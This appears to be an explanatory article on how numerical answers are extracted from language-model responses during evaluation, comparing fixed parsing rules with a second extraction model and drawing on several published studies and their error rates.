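# Using a second language model to extract numerical answers in LLM evaluations

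## How a number is taken from a written answer

Researchers who evaluate large language models often need a number from a model's answer, such as the solution to a sum, a probability, or an estimate of a quantity or duration. Models have tended to get more arithmetic right when they write out their working first, so many evaluations let the model answer in prose and extract the number afterwards. A few lines of code can do this, as can a second language model that reads the response and returns only the final number.

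A researcher sends a question to the *answering model*, the model under evaluation, which writes a free-text response. An extraction step turns the response into a *recorded value*, the entry in the dataset. The researcher then summarises the recorded values with a statistic, such as the percentage correct or an average. Nobody looks at the response after extraction unless they deliberately go back to it, so a misreading at that step can affect the result unnoticed.

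Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, used this method on nine odd estimation questions, including one about the number of black spots on all living giraffes. Some prompts mentioned a bet in which the user and a friend would donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. Other prompts swapped the causes. The team collected 100 answers from each model for each question and bet direction. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, extracted the final estimate from each answer, and the team calculated the share of estimates that would send money to the good cause. They rescaled that share so that 0 means the bet made no difference and 1 means every estimate favored the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 0.8 and GPT-5.6 scored 0.16. Extraction also affects the threshold, which is the median of the tested model's estimates when the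 prompt didn't mention a bet.

### One response, several recorded values

An invented case shows what can happen at the extraction step. Suppose the question is how many minutes one person would need to repaint all the benches in a mid-sized city park, and the answering model writes:

> A park of that size has about 48 benches, and painting each one takes roughly 25 minutes, which gives 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours. The old paint has to come off first, so I would raise that to 30 hours. Anything between 25 and 40 hours is realistic.

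The response contains seven numerals. Its *stated answer* is the number or range that a careful human reader would say it commits to. Such a reader would probably say that it withdraws the 20 hours, settles on 30, and adds the range as a margin. Since the question asked for minutes, the reader would record 1,800. *xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gave its human annotators rules that support this reading. If a response to a mathematical question gives one answer, rejects it after further calculation and gives another, the annotator takes the later one. The annotator also records "$10,000" as 10000. These rules do not determine how to treat the closing range, and another careful reader might say that the response commits only to 25 to 40 hours. Here 30 hours seems a slightly better reading.

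A *parsing rule* is fixed code, usually a regular expression (a pattern for matching text), that finds the answer by its position or by a marker such as "the answer is". The simplest such rule takes the last number. *Harnessing the Power of Multiple Minds* (2024) applies it to GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, because the prompts told the models to finish with their answer. Sometimes the answer was in one of the last sentences but not at the very end, and the researchers had to collect those cases too. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025) uses the last number only when the code finds neither a boxed answer nor a phrase like "final answer is". On the bench response, the last-number rule records 40, which is the top of the range in hours and 45 times too small as a number of minutes.

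The output of the *extraction model*, the second language model, depends on its instructions. The extraction prompt in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) includes an instruction to drop units, so "It takes about 160 minutes" becomes 160. With that instruction, the model would most likely record the bench response as 30, which is the number from the right sentence without its unit. If the model were shown the question and told to convert units, it could return 1,800. Betley and colleagues told their extraction model to reply UNKNOWN if the final answer was a range or there was any ambiguity. A permitted reply like this is called an *abstention*.

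| Reader | Likely recorded value | Compared with a stated answer of 30 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Careful human | 1,800 | Correct |
| Last-number rule | 40 | Extraction error |
| Extraction model told to drop units | 30 | Extraction error |
| Extraction model told to convert to minutes | 1,800 | Correct |
| Extraction model told to abstain on ranges | UNKNOWN | Extraction failure |

An *extraction error* is a recorded value that differs from the stated answer. An *extraction failure* is a missing value when the response does state an answer. If the second careful reader was right, the last row changes, because the response is then a *range answer* and UNKNOWN is the correct output under the instruction.

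Suppose the answering model gets the same question five times, and careful reading yields 1,200, 1,500, 1,800, 2,000 and 3,000 minutes. The spread of values from repeated asking is the *answer distribution*; real studies use far more than five. The mean, the sum divided by the count, is 1,900 minutes, and the median is 1,800. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 376,000. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 613 minutes. If the last-number rule reads the 1,800 answer as 40, the mean drops to 1,548 and the median to 1,500, while the standard deviation rises to 971, so a single misread answer makes the model's estimates look lower and less consistent than they were.

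### Extraction and judging

Extracting an answer from a response is a separate step from judging whether that answer is right. The two are easy to confuse because language models now do both, often under the name "LLM judge". Betley and colleagues, for example, use that name for a model that only extracts a number at this step.

*From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that work with images as well as text, uses DeepSeek V4 both to grade responses and to extract answers from them. On the benchmarks MathVerse and MathVision, DeepSeek V4 receives the question, the response and a reference answer (the known correct one) and marks the response correct or incorrect. On MathVista, it receives the question and the response and extracts the final answer, which ordinary code then compares with the reference.

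A verdict can be right even when the extraction behind it is wrong. Yu and colleagues give an example from OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation framework. The correct option was C, and the response dismissed A and chose D. The framework's parsing rule extracted A, compared it with C and correctly marked the response wrong. Misreading one wrong answer as another doesn't change the score, which is why Yu and colleagues find that judgement accuracy is higher than extraction accuracy. On new tasks, the smallest version of xFinder, their purpose-trained extraction model, extracted 93.42% of answers correctly, while 97.61% of the system's verdicts were correct. An extraction error can also cause a wrong response to be marked correct. In an example from *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024), the answer to a problem is 2 and the model writes "On day 2, Sally bought 9 dolls". The parsing rule extracts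 the 2 and the response is marked correct. The study found only a handful of such cases.

Where a reference answer exists, evaluators can skip extraction. For part of its tests, *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) shows GPT-4.1 the response and the reference and asks for one of three labels: Correct, Incorrect or Not Attempted. A reference also lets evaluators identify which parsed answers are wrong, so they can use a second model on those alone. *From Next-Token to Mathematics* applies a parsing rule to every response, then has Llama-3 70B reread only the ones that came out wrong.

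The giraffe question has no known answer to compare against, because nobody has counted the spots. Judging each estimate separately would not give the median or show how far a bet moved it. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) has a target, but it is a whole distribution. The benchmark asks a model for one random draw from, for instance, a Poisson distribution with rate 18 (a standard model for counts of events), repeats the request 100 times, and tests whether the 100 values could plausibly have come from the same source as 10,000 true draws. A judge who saw a single reply of 17 would have no reason to mark it wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the test on 97.76% of problems with two draws per problem, but on 4.70% with 100. The failure is visible only when many values are tested together, so the evaluation needs the number from each reply.

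Scoring a forecast requires its probability, even though the event eventually happens or does not, because a 70% forecast is not clearly right or wrong. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) used an additional model to read each forecast and output only the probability, then took the mean of eight such predictions. It scored them with the Brier score, the average of $(f-o)^2$, where $f$ is the forecast, $o$ is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% for an event that occurs scores 0.09. If the extraction step records 0.07 instead of 0.7, the same forecast scores 0.86.

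In tests of bias the truth may be available and still not be what the researcher wants. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, studied anchoring, the pull that a number in the prompt exerts on a later estimate. The anchors were 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. The index of anchoring was

$$AI = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate after high anchor}) - \ln(\text{estimate after low anchor})}{\ln(\text{high anchor}) - \ln(\text{low anchor})}$$

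The formula gives 0 if the estimates do not move and 1 if they move as far as the anchors do. A judge could correctly mark both estimates wrong without providing the numbers the formula needs.

### From one model prompted twice to two models

Using a separate model call to extract the answer goes back at least to *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022). The first prompt gives the question and adds "Let's think step by step", and the model writes out its reasoning. The second prompt repeats the question and the reasoning and ends with "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the same model completes. A parsing rule then takes the final number from that completion. For example, it reduces "probably 375 and 376" to 375.

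The paper became known for its first step, which raised accuracy on the arithmetic set MultiArith from 17.7% to 78.7%. In an early measurement of the second step, Kojima and colleagues also reran their tests with the plainer ending "The answer is". Accuracy on AddSub, another arithmetic set, rose from 69.6% to 74.7%. They always took the model's most probable next word, so the reasoning should have been the same in both runs, and the five-point gain should come from the wording of the extraction prompt. On most of the other arithmetic sets, the difference was below two points.

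*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023) kept the two-step form. The model reaches "125 + 498 = 623 pounds" in its reasoning and, when prompted again, returns 623. *MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 6,141 mathematical problems with images, gave the second step to a different model. The models under test had begun to write long responses that template rules handled poorly, so GPT-4 extracted the short answer, and code normalised and scored it. In a preliminary check on 200 examples, GPT-4 extracted the answer text with more than 99.5% accuracy. A weak answering model no longer had to do its own extraction, but the extraction model now had to interpret text it had not written.

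### Where researchers disagree

One position is that evaluators should fix the answer format in advance so that nobody has to interpret the response. Jhang's prompts require a last line of the form "Probability: NN%", which a parser reads, with one retry if parsing fails. *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) takes the last boxed answer and counts every extraction failure as incorrect. A parsing rule returns the same value for the same text each time, and anyone with the code can check why. However, a model can lose marks for layout. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns that outsiders can hardly separate following the format from correctness unless researchers publish the extraction code and the outputs.

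Others prefer to have a second language model read the response, because responses can contain revisions, changes of unit and hedges. A rule based on a number's position can't be used to interpret a sentence like "I would raise that to 30 hours". Lu, Pratt, Betley and their colleagues all use a second model. Some evaluations combine the two methods. For example, Abaskohi and colleagues ask for a marked format and call GPT-4o-mini only when their parser fails.

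A third view accepts the reading model but holds that researchers should measure its error against human readings and then correct for it. On this view, a single high accuracy figure is not enough. In a check of 200 examples, one mistake is half a percentage point, and a sample that small cannot show whether mistakes are concentrated in the responses of one answering model or one experimental condition, a pattern called *differential error*. Betley's study would only lose some data if its extraction model abstained equally often under both directions of the bet, regardless of the size of the estimate. But if the model abstained more often on low estimates in one direction only, the remaining estimates would shift, which would look like bias in the answering model.

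## The case for fixed answer formats and parsing rules

Anyone can inspect a parsing rule and rerun it to check its results. The rule will still work in five years, when a commercial extraction model may no longer exist, and applying it to a million responses costs almost nothing.

A strict rule also fails visibly. If the code looks for a line that begins "Final answer:" and the response has no such line, the dataset gets an empty cell. The researcher can count the empty cells for each model and condition before calculating anything else. An extraction model might instead fill the same cell with a plausible number.

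Defenders of parsing rules also argue that an evaluation should test whether a model follows the requested format. Software that uses a model's output needs the number in the agreed place, so a model that puts it elsewhere has failed part of the task.

### How a cascade finds the number

Evaluators usually write a cascade of patterns, which tries the most specific pattern first and moves to a looser one when it finds no match. The code might look for a marker that the prompt requested, then for an expression inside `\boxed{}` (the LaTeX command for framing a result), then for a phrase such as "the answer is", and finally for the last number in the response. Each step can fail in a different way. The endings below are invented variations on the bench response, with a stated answer of 1,800 minutes.

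| Step | Ending of the response | Recorded value |
|---|---|---|
| Text after "Final answer:" | "Final answer: 30 hours, so 1,800 minutes" | The whole phrase, which is not a number |
| Last boxed expression | The model boxes 1,200 for the painting, then adds the stripping time in prose | 1,200 |
| Phrase "the answer is" | "You might think the answer is 1,200, but stripping the old paint makes it 1,800" | 1,200 |
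| Last number | "That makes 1,800 minutes, going by the city's 2019 bench survey" | 2019 |

The early steps in a parsing cascade often find nothing. A final step that takes the last number in the response almost always returns a value, because nearly every response to a numerical question contains a digit. Each fallback therefore fills some empty cells with correct values and others with wrong ones, such as a year mentioned in the response. A cascade that ends this way will have a very low failure rate, which is weak evidence that its error rate is low.

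An easy precaution is to record which step supplied each value. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 existing benchmarks, reports this for 15 models on Korean questions. Qwen3-14B boxed its answer in 99.89% of responses, while Gemma-3-4B did so in 2.01%.

Once the code has found the right text, it still has to convert it to a number and, if there is a reference answer, compare the two. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a few cases in which a widely used toolkit, the LM Evaluation Harness, marked "24.0" wrong because it compared the answer with the reference, "24", as strings of characters. The two values are equal, so this is more a comparison error than an extraction error, and it would not affect a study that converted its values to numbers before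 averaging them. More often, the model put extra information after its answer, so the last number in the response could be a different one.

### Human readers against the last-number rule

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether models had learned the GSM8K word problems themselves instead of the arithmetic. They commissioned 1,205 new problems of the same style and difficulty, called GSM1k, and looked for models that scored lower on the new set. The toolkit took the last number in each response. For 11 of the models, human annotators also extracted the answers that did not follow the expected format. These are four of the 11:

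| Model | GSM1k, human | GSM1k, last number | GSM8K, human | GSM8K, last number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.2% | 82.5% | 95.5% | 80.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 93.3% | 74.4% | 92.6% | 71.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 92.8% | 96.2% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 90.1% | 89.5% | 91.7% | 89.6% |

Claude 3 Opus had the best GSM1k score of the 11 models when humans extracted the answers, but it fell to eighth under the last-number rule, behind Mistral Large, which it had beaten by almost eight points. These models are now old, but the example shows how much a simple rule can distort a ranking.

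The conclusion about overfitting still held because it depended on the difference between a model's two scores. The rule lowered Claude 3 Opus's score by 12.7 points on GSM1k and 15.3 on GSM8K, so most of the loss cancelled out. A researcher who only compares a model with itself can use a fairly bad parser, as long as it is about equally bad in both conditions.

That condition may not always hold. Zhang and colleagues chose the 11 models for their high accuracy, so the check left out the models with the largest drops, such as Yi-6B-Chat, which scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Their results for DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL are also worrying. With the standard prompt, it scored 18.7% on GSM8K and 21.7% on GSM1k, which gives no sign of overfitting. With another prompt, whose worked examples all end with "The answer is" and a number, it scored 76.0% and 69.6%, a drop of 6.4 points. The answer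 format seems the most likely reason for the higher scores, since a model that can solve three quarters of the problems with one set of examples should not lose most of that ability with another. If so, a formatting problem hid the drop between test sets that the study was designed to detect.

### Separators and numerals

A parsing rule also depends on how people write numbers, which varies between languages. MGSM is a benchmark of 250 English math word problems, professionally translated into ten other languages. When Peter, Vilar and colleagues first ran it for *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Such a gap looks like evidence of how well mathematical ability carries over between languages.

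Much of it came from the parser, which the team had taken from Kaggle, a data-science website. The code kept the text after the word for "answer", deleted every comma, treated a full stop as a decimal point and dropped any zeros at the end of the decimals. If a French response gave the bench answer as "1.800", with a full stop separating the thousands, the code would return 1.8. It would also turn "1 800" into 800 and "1800,00" into 180000, and none of these errors would leave an empty cell.

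Peter and colleagues wrote a new rule that takes the last run of digits and separators, drops a final ",00" or ".00", and deletes the remaining separators. They also converted Bengali numerals to the digits 0 to 9. Because they had found translation errors in the questions too, they scored the models with each combination of old and new questions and parsers, which isolates the parser's effect.

| Model and language | Old questions, old parser | Old questions, new parser | New questions, new parser |
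|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 97.6% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5, French | 80.0% | 90.0% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek V3, French | 91.2% | 91.2% | 98.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2% | 86.4% | 91.2% |

The new parser alone raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points and Gemma's Bengali score by 41. It did not change DeepSeek V3's French score, presumably because that model already wrote its final numbers in a form the old parser could handle.

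This result supports arguments for both fixed parsers and extraction models. The team found the fault by reading a few lines of code, fixed it for every model at once, and could rescore the old responses. A similar fault in an extraction model would be harder to find and repair. On the other hand, the faulty parser was public and widely used, and its errors looked like properties of the models being tested. The new rule also works only because every MGSM answer is a whole number. It would turn 2.5 hours into 25 and a probability of 0.7 into 07. Peter and colleagues warn that other tasks would need a different version. Those tasks would include most estimation and forecasting studies.

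### Counting a missing format as a wrong answer

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* provides the clearest test of the argument that following a format is part of competence. The researchers told the models, in both English and Korean, to put the final answer in a box. Extraction failed for 97.99% of Gemma-3-4B's Korean responses and 13.33% of its English ones. The researchers counted these failures as incorrect, partly because following instructions in Korean is part of a model's ability in Korean. The instruction was the same in both languages, so the difference reflects something about the model.

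The researchers then improved the Korean fallback rule and rescored every response. The failure rate fell below 15% for every model, and the rankings barely changed, with a correlation of 0.99 between old and new (1 means an identical order). Most of the remaining difference came from Gemma-3-4B. One table in the paper lists 43.40% of that model's Korean responses as still unread and another lists 1.14%, perhaps because they describe different versions of the fallback.

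A hand check of the remaining failures also favors the rule. The researchers read 160 of them, ten per model, and found only two with a valid answer that the code had missed. The other 158 gave irrelevant explanations, repeated the answer options or gave no answer, so they had no stated answer to extract and were not extraction failures in the sense used here. However, many BenchHub questions ask for an option letter instead of a number, and letters are probably easier to find by rule.

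Whether to penalise a missing box depends on what the score is meant to measure. The 97.99% is useful to someone choosing a model to feed a Korean database, but it is mostly noise to someone testing how well the model answers questions about Korean history, since at least half of those responses contained an answer that a slightly better parsing rule could find. Reporting format failures and accuracy separately would be more informative.

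Researchers also can't mark a parsing failure as incorrect when the question has no known answer, such as how many spots the giraffes have. The response drops out, and the average then includes only the responses that followed the format.

### How often rules fail, and how visibly

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison. It tested 36 open models on 15 benchmarks and told them to end with "Final answer:" and the answer. The table gives the share of responses in which the parsing rule found nothing, for GSM8K and for MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

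| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.6% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.2% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 25.4% | 92.1% |
| Falcon-3 1B | 59.9% | 77.7% |

Larger models usually followed the format more often, but Llama-3 70B did far worse than the 8B version. An evaluator could not have predicted this from the model's general ability, so they would have to check each model's failure rate.

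Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared the rule's verdicts with those of a large judge model, which agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 responses. Across the five mathematical benchmarks, the rule understated Llama-3 70B's accuracy by 30.4 points, 29.0 of them because of parsing failures, and lowered its rank among the 36 models by an average of 13 places. The study's limit of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) per response is unlikely to explain the 29 points. It may have caused some of the failures on the hardest problems by cutting responses off before they reached an answer, but the judge should have marked those responses wrong too.

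Another of their experiments is relevant to the claim that rules fail visibly. They trained a small model to judge whether an answer matches the reference. On the mathematical benchmarks, the parsing rule alone agreed with the large judge on 87.3% of responses. Agreement rose to 89.9% when the small model judged only the responses where the rule had found nothing, and to 93.9% when it judged every response. Only about two fifths of the full improvement therefore came from responses where the rule had found nothing. The rest came from responses where the rule had found some text but the verdict was still wrong.

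Some of those hidden errors occur when the code compares the answer with the reference, a step that an estimation study doesn't need. For Gemma-3 27B, this comparison accounted for 9.7 of the 10.8 points lost on mathematics. But an evaluator who inspects only the empty cells will still miss many errors. The hand check of BenchHub could not have revealed them either, because all 160 responses were ones where the rule had found nothing.

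### Why one team kept its rules

Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) tried both a parsing rule and extraction by a second model in *REST*, and kept the parsing rule. Their evaluation puts several problems, up to 12, into one prompt and asks the model to box each answer. For two versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, they also had Gemma-3-27B extract the answers, telling it to copy each final answer even if it was wrong and to write "None" for any problem without one.

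| Model and extraction method | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, rule | 89.06% | 66.75% | 36.06% | 16.53% | 11.37% |
| 7B, extraction model | 90.00% | 70.59% | 41.05% | 18.32% | 14.16% |
| 32B, rule | 95.50% | 88.97% | 86.24% | 52.51% | 33.83% |
| 32B, extraction model | 95.83% | 92.18% | 87.48% | 53.63% | 34.39% |

All ten scores rose by between 0.3 and 5.0 points, which Pan and colleagues considered a modest gain. They kept the rule because an extraction model would make the evaluation much more expensive and might make the results less stable. The added expense is plausible, since they tested 34 models on seven benchmarks and the responses were long. They did not measure stability in this comparison.

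Their choice of the rule makes sense for comparing models, which was their main purpose. On MATH500, the 32B model led by 22.2 points with the rule and by 21.6 with the extraction model. The choice is harder to defend if the scores themselves matter. On AIME25, a set of difficult competition problems, the 7B model got credit for about a quarter more correct answers with the extraction model than with the rule.

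The higher scores don't prove that the extraction model extracted answers more accurately, because solving a problem itself instead of copying the answer would also raise the score. This is presumably why the prompt includes a rule against it. Somebody would have to read the responses on which the two methods disagreed to find out whether this happened.

### Forcing the answering model into a schema

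Most of these failures happen because models did not follow the requested format. Constrained decoding is a stricter remedy that forces them to follow it. Software checks each possible next token against a schema, such as a JSON object (a standard format for structured data) with one numerical field, and blocks any token that would break the schema. The parser will then always find a number unless the response is cut off. Researchers disagree about whether the constraint makes the answers less accurate.

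*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that format restrictions reduced performance on reasoning tasks. The company .txt, which makes software for constrained decoding, replied that the paper had used weaker prompts for structured output, and found no loss when it reran the tests. Pan and colleagues avoided JSON because earlier studies had found it harmful, and asked only for boxed answers.

In newer work on a related question, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared a prompt that allowed only the final answer line, one that let the model reason before that line, and one with no format instruction. The scores are averages over all their models.

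| Benchmark | Answer line only | Reasoning, then answer line | No format instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.1% | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| ASDiv | 68.2% | 81.5% | 82.1% |
| MATH | 49.3% | 60.2% | 57.3% |
| AIME24 | 18.1% | 19.8% | 18.1% |
| AIME25 | 13.2% | 14.4% | 15.7% |

Asking models for a final answer line after their reasoning lowered scores little or not at all, and on MATH they did slightly better with the instruction. Allowing only the final line lowered GSM8K scores by 30.5 points. The drop seems to come from losing the reasoning, since both prompts used the same answer format.

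These were instructions in a prompt, not constrained decoding, so they can't settle the dispute about schemas, but they do suggest checking whether a schema leaves room for reasoning before the answer. A schema with a single numerical field leaves none. A schema with fields for both the answer and the reasoning has the same problem if the answer comes first, because the model writes in order and gives a number before working it out. Putting a free-text field first and the number last should avoid most of the loss. Models that reason in a separate stage before writing their response should also lose less, as long as the schema applies only to the response.

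On estimation questions, a fixed format can also lose information in a way that accuracy scores can't show. If the schema has one numerical field, a model that would have written "anything between 25 and 40 hours" has to choose one number. The parser will read that number perfectly, but the dataset won't show that the model would have given a range. A researcher who wants to keep that information has to give the schema separate fields for the lower and upper ends.

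## The case for a second model that reads the answer

Researchers usually run a numerical evaluation to find out what answer a model reached. If a model measures a tumour correctly but puts the result in bold type instead of between the requested tags, a strict parsing rule finds nothing, and the evaluation counts the correct measurement as a miss. An extraction model can find the number wherever it appears in the response.

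When a parsing rule returns an empty cell, the response may not give a number at all, or it may give a clear one in a form that the programmer did not expect. Code cannot distinguish these cases, but a language model that reads the whole response usually can. Yu and colleagues also worry that models may come to fit their responses to the formats that parsing rules handle most easily, which would raise scores without improving the answers.

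### Rereading half a million medical measurements

MedVision's *Benchmark pipeline overview* describes a benchmark that tests whether models can take measurements from medical images. The model gives the two axes of a tumour or lesion in millimetres in one task, a single angle or distance in another, and the coordinates of a box in the third. The published scores count an answer only if it appears between a pair of answer tags. The team later used a second model, Gemma 4 31B, to reread every response from 18 models, as MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* explains.

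| Task | Responses | Rejected by the rule | Highest rejection rate | Success with the rule | Success after rereading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour and lesion size | 43,938 | 23.0% | Llama-3.2-11B, 85% | 77.0% | 89.7% |
| Angle and distance | 37,080 | 26.2% | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 90.8% | 73.8% | 90.1% |
| Detection | 415,278 | 6.6% | GLM-4.6V, 40.0% | 93.4% | 98.4% |

Llama-3.2-11B's success rate on tumours and lesions rose from 14.5% with the strict rule to 97.9% with rereading by a second model. "Success" seems to mean only that the pipeline obtained a usable answer, not that the measurement was correct, because each success rate with the rule is exactly 100% minus the share of rejected responses. The benchmark reports the size of the measurement errors separately. Rereading matters for that figure too, because with the strict rule, the model's average error could be calculated only from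 the 15% or so of its responses that used the tags.

Rereading the rejected responses recovered about 32,000 answers. These made up 55% of the rejected responses on tumours and lesions, 62% on angles and distances, and 76% on detection. Most of the remaining responses gave no answer because the model declined or stopped early. The strict rule had put these in the same category as the recovered answers. A different model had the highest rejection rate on each task, so the team could not have fixed the comparison by making an exception for one model.

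Critics worry that an extraction model will record a plausible number that the response does not contain. To guard against this, MedVision withholds the image and the true measurement from the extraction model, so it cannot redo the task or choose a number because it is close to the truth. The model must also quote the sentence containing the answer. Code then looks for that quotation in the original response and reads the digits from it, so the dataset does not depend on the model copying the number correctly.

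The check confirms that the answering model wrote the number, but not that it was the model's final answer. For the bench response, an extraction model could quote "which gives 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours" and pass, even though the response's final answer is 30 hours. The pipeline keeps every quotation, so a person can at least look for such mistakes.

An extraction model is less repeatable than a parsing rule. Its output varies between runs, even on identical hardware and with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. MedVision traces this to small numerical differences in the software that runs the model, and advises researchers to publish the saved outputs instead of expecting anyone to reproduce them. Others can then use the saved outputs to recompute every score and inspect every quotation.

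Compute is less of an obstacle than critics suggest. The full run processed half a million responses in about 13 hours on two H100 graphics processors, or roughly 19,000 responses per processor per hour. A regular expression needs far less compute, but generating the responses probably took much more.

### Training a model to extract answers

Yu and colleagues made the same case in 2024 with xFinder. They collected responses from ten models on eight tasks. For the training data, GPT-4 labelled the final answer in each response twice, with two different prompts. People then relabelled every mathematical response and any other response on which the two labels differed. The team fine-tuned 19 small models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 26,900 labelled responses. Each xFinder model receives the question, the response, the type of answer and the range of permitted answers, and returns the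 answer or reports that there is no valid one.

The table shows how often each method extracted the right answer from 4,482 responses to 11 new tasks. People had labelled the responses in two rounds.

| Method | Letter options | Mathematics | All questions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCompass rule | 77.50% | 68.13% | 74.38% |
| LM Evaluation Harness rule | 65.94% | 20.94% | 67.80% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 65.78% | 67.03% | 69.57% |
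| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.77% | 92.34% | 93.42% |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.47% | 95.47% | 95.18% |

OpenCompass, the best rule-based extractor, scored 74.38% on letter options and mathematics alone, while the smallest xFinder scored 93.42% on a set that also included short texts and category labels. This difference in coverage matters little, since xFinder scored above 92% on every type. A bigger reservation is that the prompts did not require responses to have a standard ending, which made the test hard for rules. On a separate test set whose prompts did require one, the best rule-based extractor scored 81.13% and the smallest xFinder 96.88%, narrowing the gap from 19 points to 16.

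The extraction method alone can determine a published score. On GSM8K, the extraction rules of three frameworks gave Llama-3-8B accuracies of 80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2%, while xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers, gave 80.2%. The first rule was therefore about right, but a researcher who used only one framework could not have known whether its rule was accurate.

With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4 did worse than the best rule, which complicates the case for extraction models. Lu and colleagues had found GPT-4 more than 99.5% accurate in their preliminary check for MathVista, but the two tests used different prompts and responses, and may have used different standards for a correct extraction. A researcher therefore can't assume that a model's accuracy in one study will hold with another prompt. Training also made extraction cheaper. Processing 800 questions cost about $0.02 with the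 smallest xFinder and $5.06 with GPT-4.

### The instructions in an extraction prompt

Most researchers prompt a general model to extract answers rather than train one for the task. The prompt's wording determines how the model treats revisions, units and hedges. Betley et al. and Abaskohi et al. both published their full prompts, which differ on several points.

| Instruction | Betley and colleagues | Abaskohi and colleagues |
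|---|---|---|
| How many numbers | The final single-number estimate | One number, presented as the final answer |
| Form | Plain integer, with shorthand expanded | A number in a JSON field |
| Unit | None in the general prompt, whole days in the duration prompt | None |
| Wrapper | A pair of tags | A JSON object with a rationale and a number |
| Calculation | Needed for shorthand and durations | Forbidden |
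| Ambiguity | UNKNOWN if there is any | null if no number is confidently the final answer |
| Range | UNKNOWN | No instruction |

If the extraction model isn't told to return only one number, it might return "1,200 for the painting, 1,800 in total", and the code would have to choose between the two. The instruction moves that choice to the extraction model, which has read the context. But it can also conceal that a response gave two figures without choosing one. If an answering model gives a best case and a worst case and commits to neither, the dataset will contain one of them or nothing.

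The instruction also needs a rule for responses that contain several candidate answers. For numbers, Abaskohi and colleagues have the extraction model return null when it is not confident. For their shuffling task, in which the answering model puts a short list into random order, they have the extraction model take the first complete list. That may be reasonable when a response offers two shuffles joined by "or", but it would be a bad rule for estimates, where a later number often replaces an earlier one.

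The extraction model should convert an estimate of "2.5 million" spots to plain digits, 2500000, and the general prompt from Betley and colleagues gives this conversion as an example. Copying only the 2.5 would make the value a million times too small. However, the model has to write the right number of zeros, and one missing zero produces a tenfold error that may still look like a plausible estimate. The prompt requires an integer, which suits counts of giraffe spots, but if someone reused it for forecasts, a probability of 0.7 would have to become 0 or 1.

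Code also has to parse the extraction model's reply, so formatting is still a problem, though a smaller one. If the reply uses tags, the code can ignore anything outside them. A JSON object fails to parse if the model adds a comment or leaves out a bracket, but it can hold several fields. Abaskohi and colleagues use one field for a rationale, in which the extraction model quotes the exact text that contains the number and gives its location. The rationale comes before the number, so the model has to locate the answer before it gives a value. This rules out invented numbers only if code then searches the response for the quoted text, as in MedVision.

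Abaskohi and colleagues forbid the extraction model to infer or calculate anything. This stops it from completing an unfinished answer. Suppose a response to the bench question breaks off after "48 benches at 25 minutes each". Without this rule, the extraction model could multiply the two numbers and return 1,200, and the dataset would record a total that the answering model never gave.

The rule against calculating also makes the extraction model miss some clear answers. If the bench question asks for minutes and the response concludes with "30 hours", the model can return 30, which is wrong, or null. Each team's choice suits its task, because random draws are usually short plain numbers and estimates of giraffe spots run into the millions. A study that needs both safeguards could have the extraction model copy the number and its unit into separate fields, here "30" and "hours", and leave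 the multiplication to code. The code could also check that the copied text appears in the response. This check would not work if the model returned 1,800, because those digits do not appear in the bench response.

**Abstaining when the answer is unclear.** An extraction model that isn't allowed to abstain may return a number for every response, including refusals. Abaskohi and colleagues give a good reason to allow abstention, which is that an incomplete response may repeat the parameters from the question. The answering models had only 64 tokens for most replies. Suppose a model runs out of tokens after writing "For a Poisson distribution with rate 18". If the extraction model records 18 as the answer, nobody could detect the mistake from the dataset alone, because 18 is a very plausible draw.

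It is harder to decide how readily the model should abstain. Betley and colleagues tell it to answer UNKNOWN if there is "any ambiguity", which is very strict, since almost any hedged response contains some. They also require UNKNOWN when a response gives a best guess and then keeps reasoning without committing to a final estimate. Strict wording replaces some wrong values with missing ones. This is usually an improvement if the missing values are few and occur about equally often in each condition, which the researcher can check by counting the UNKNOWN replies.

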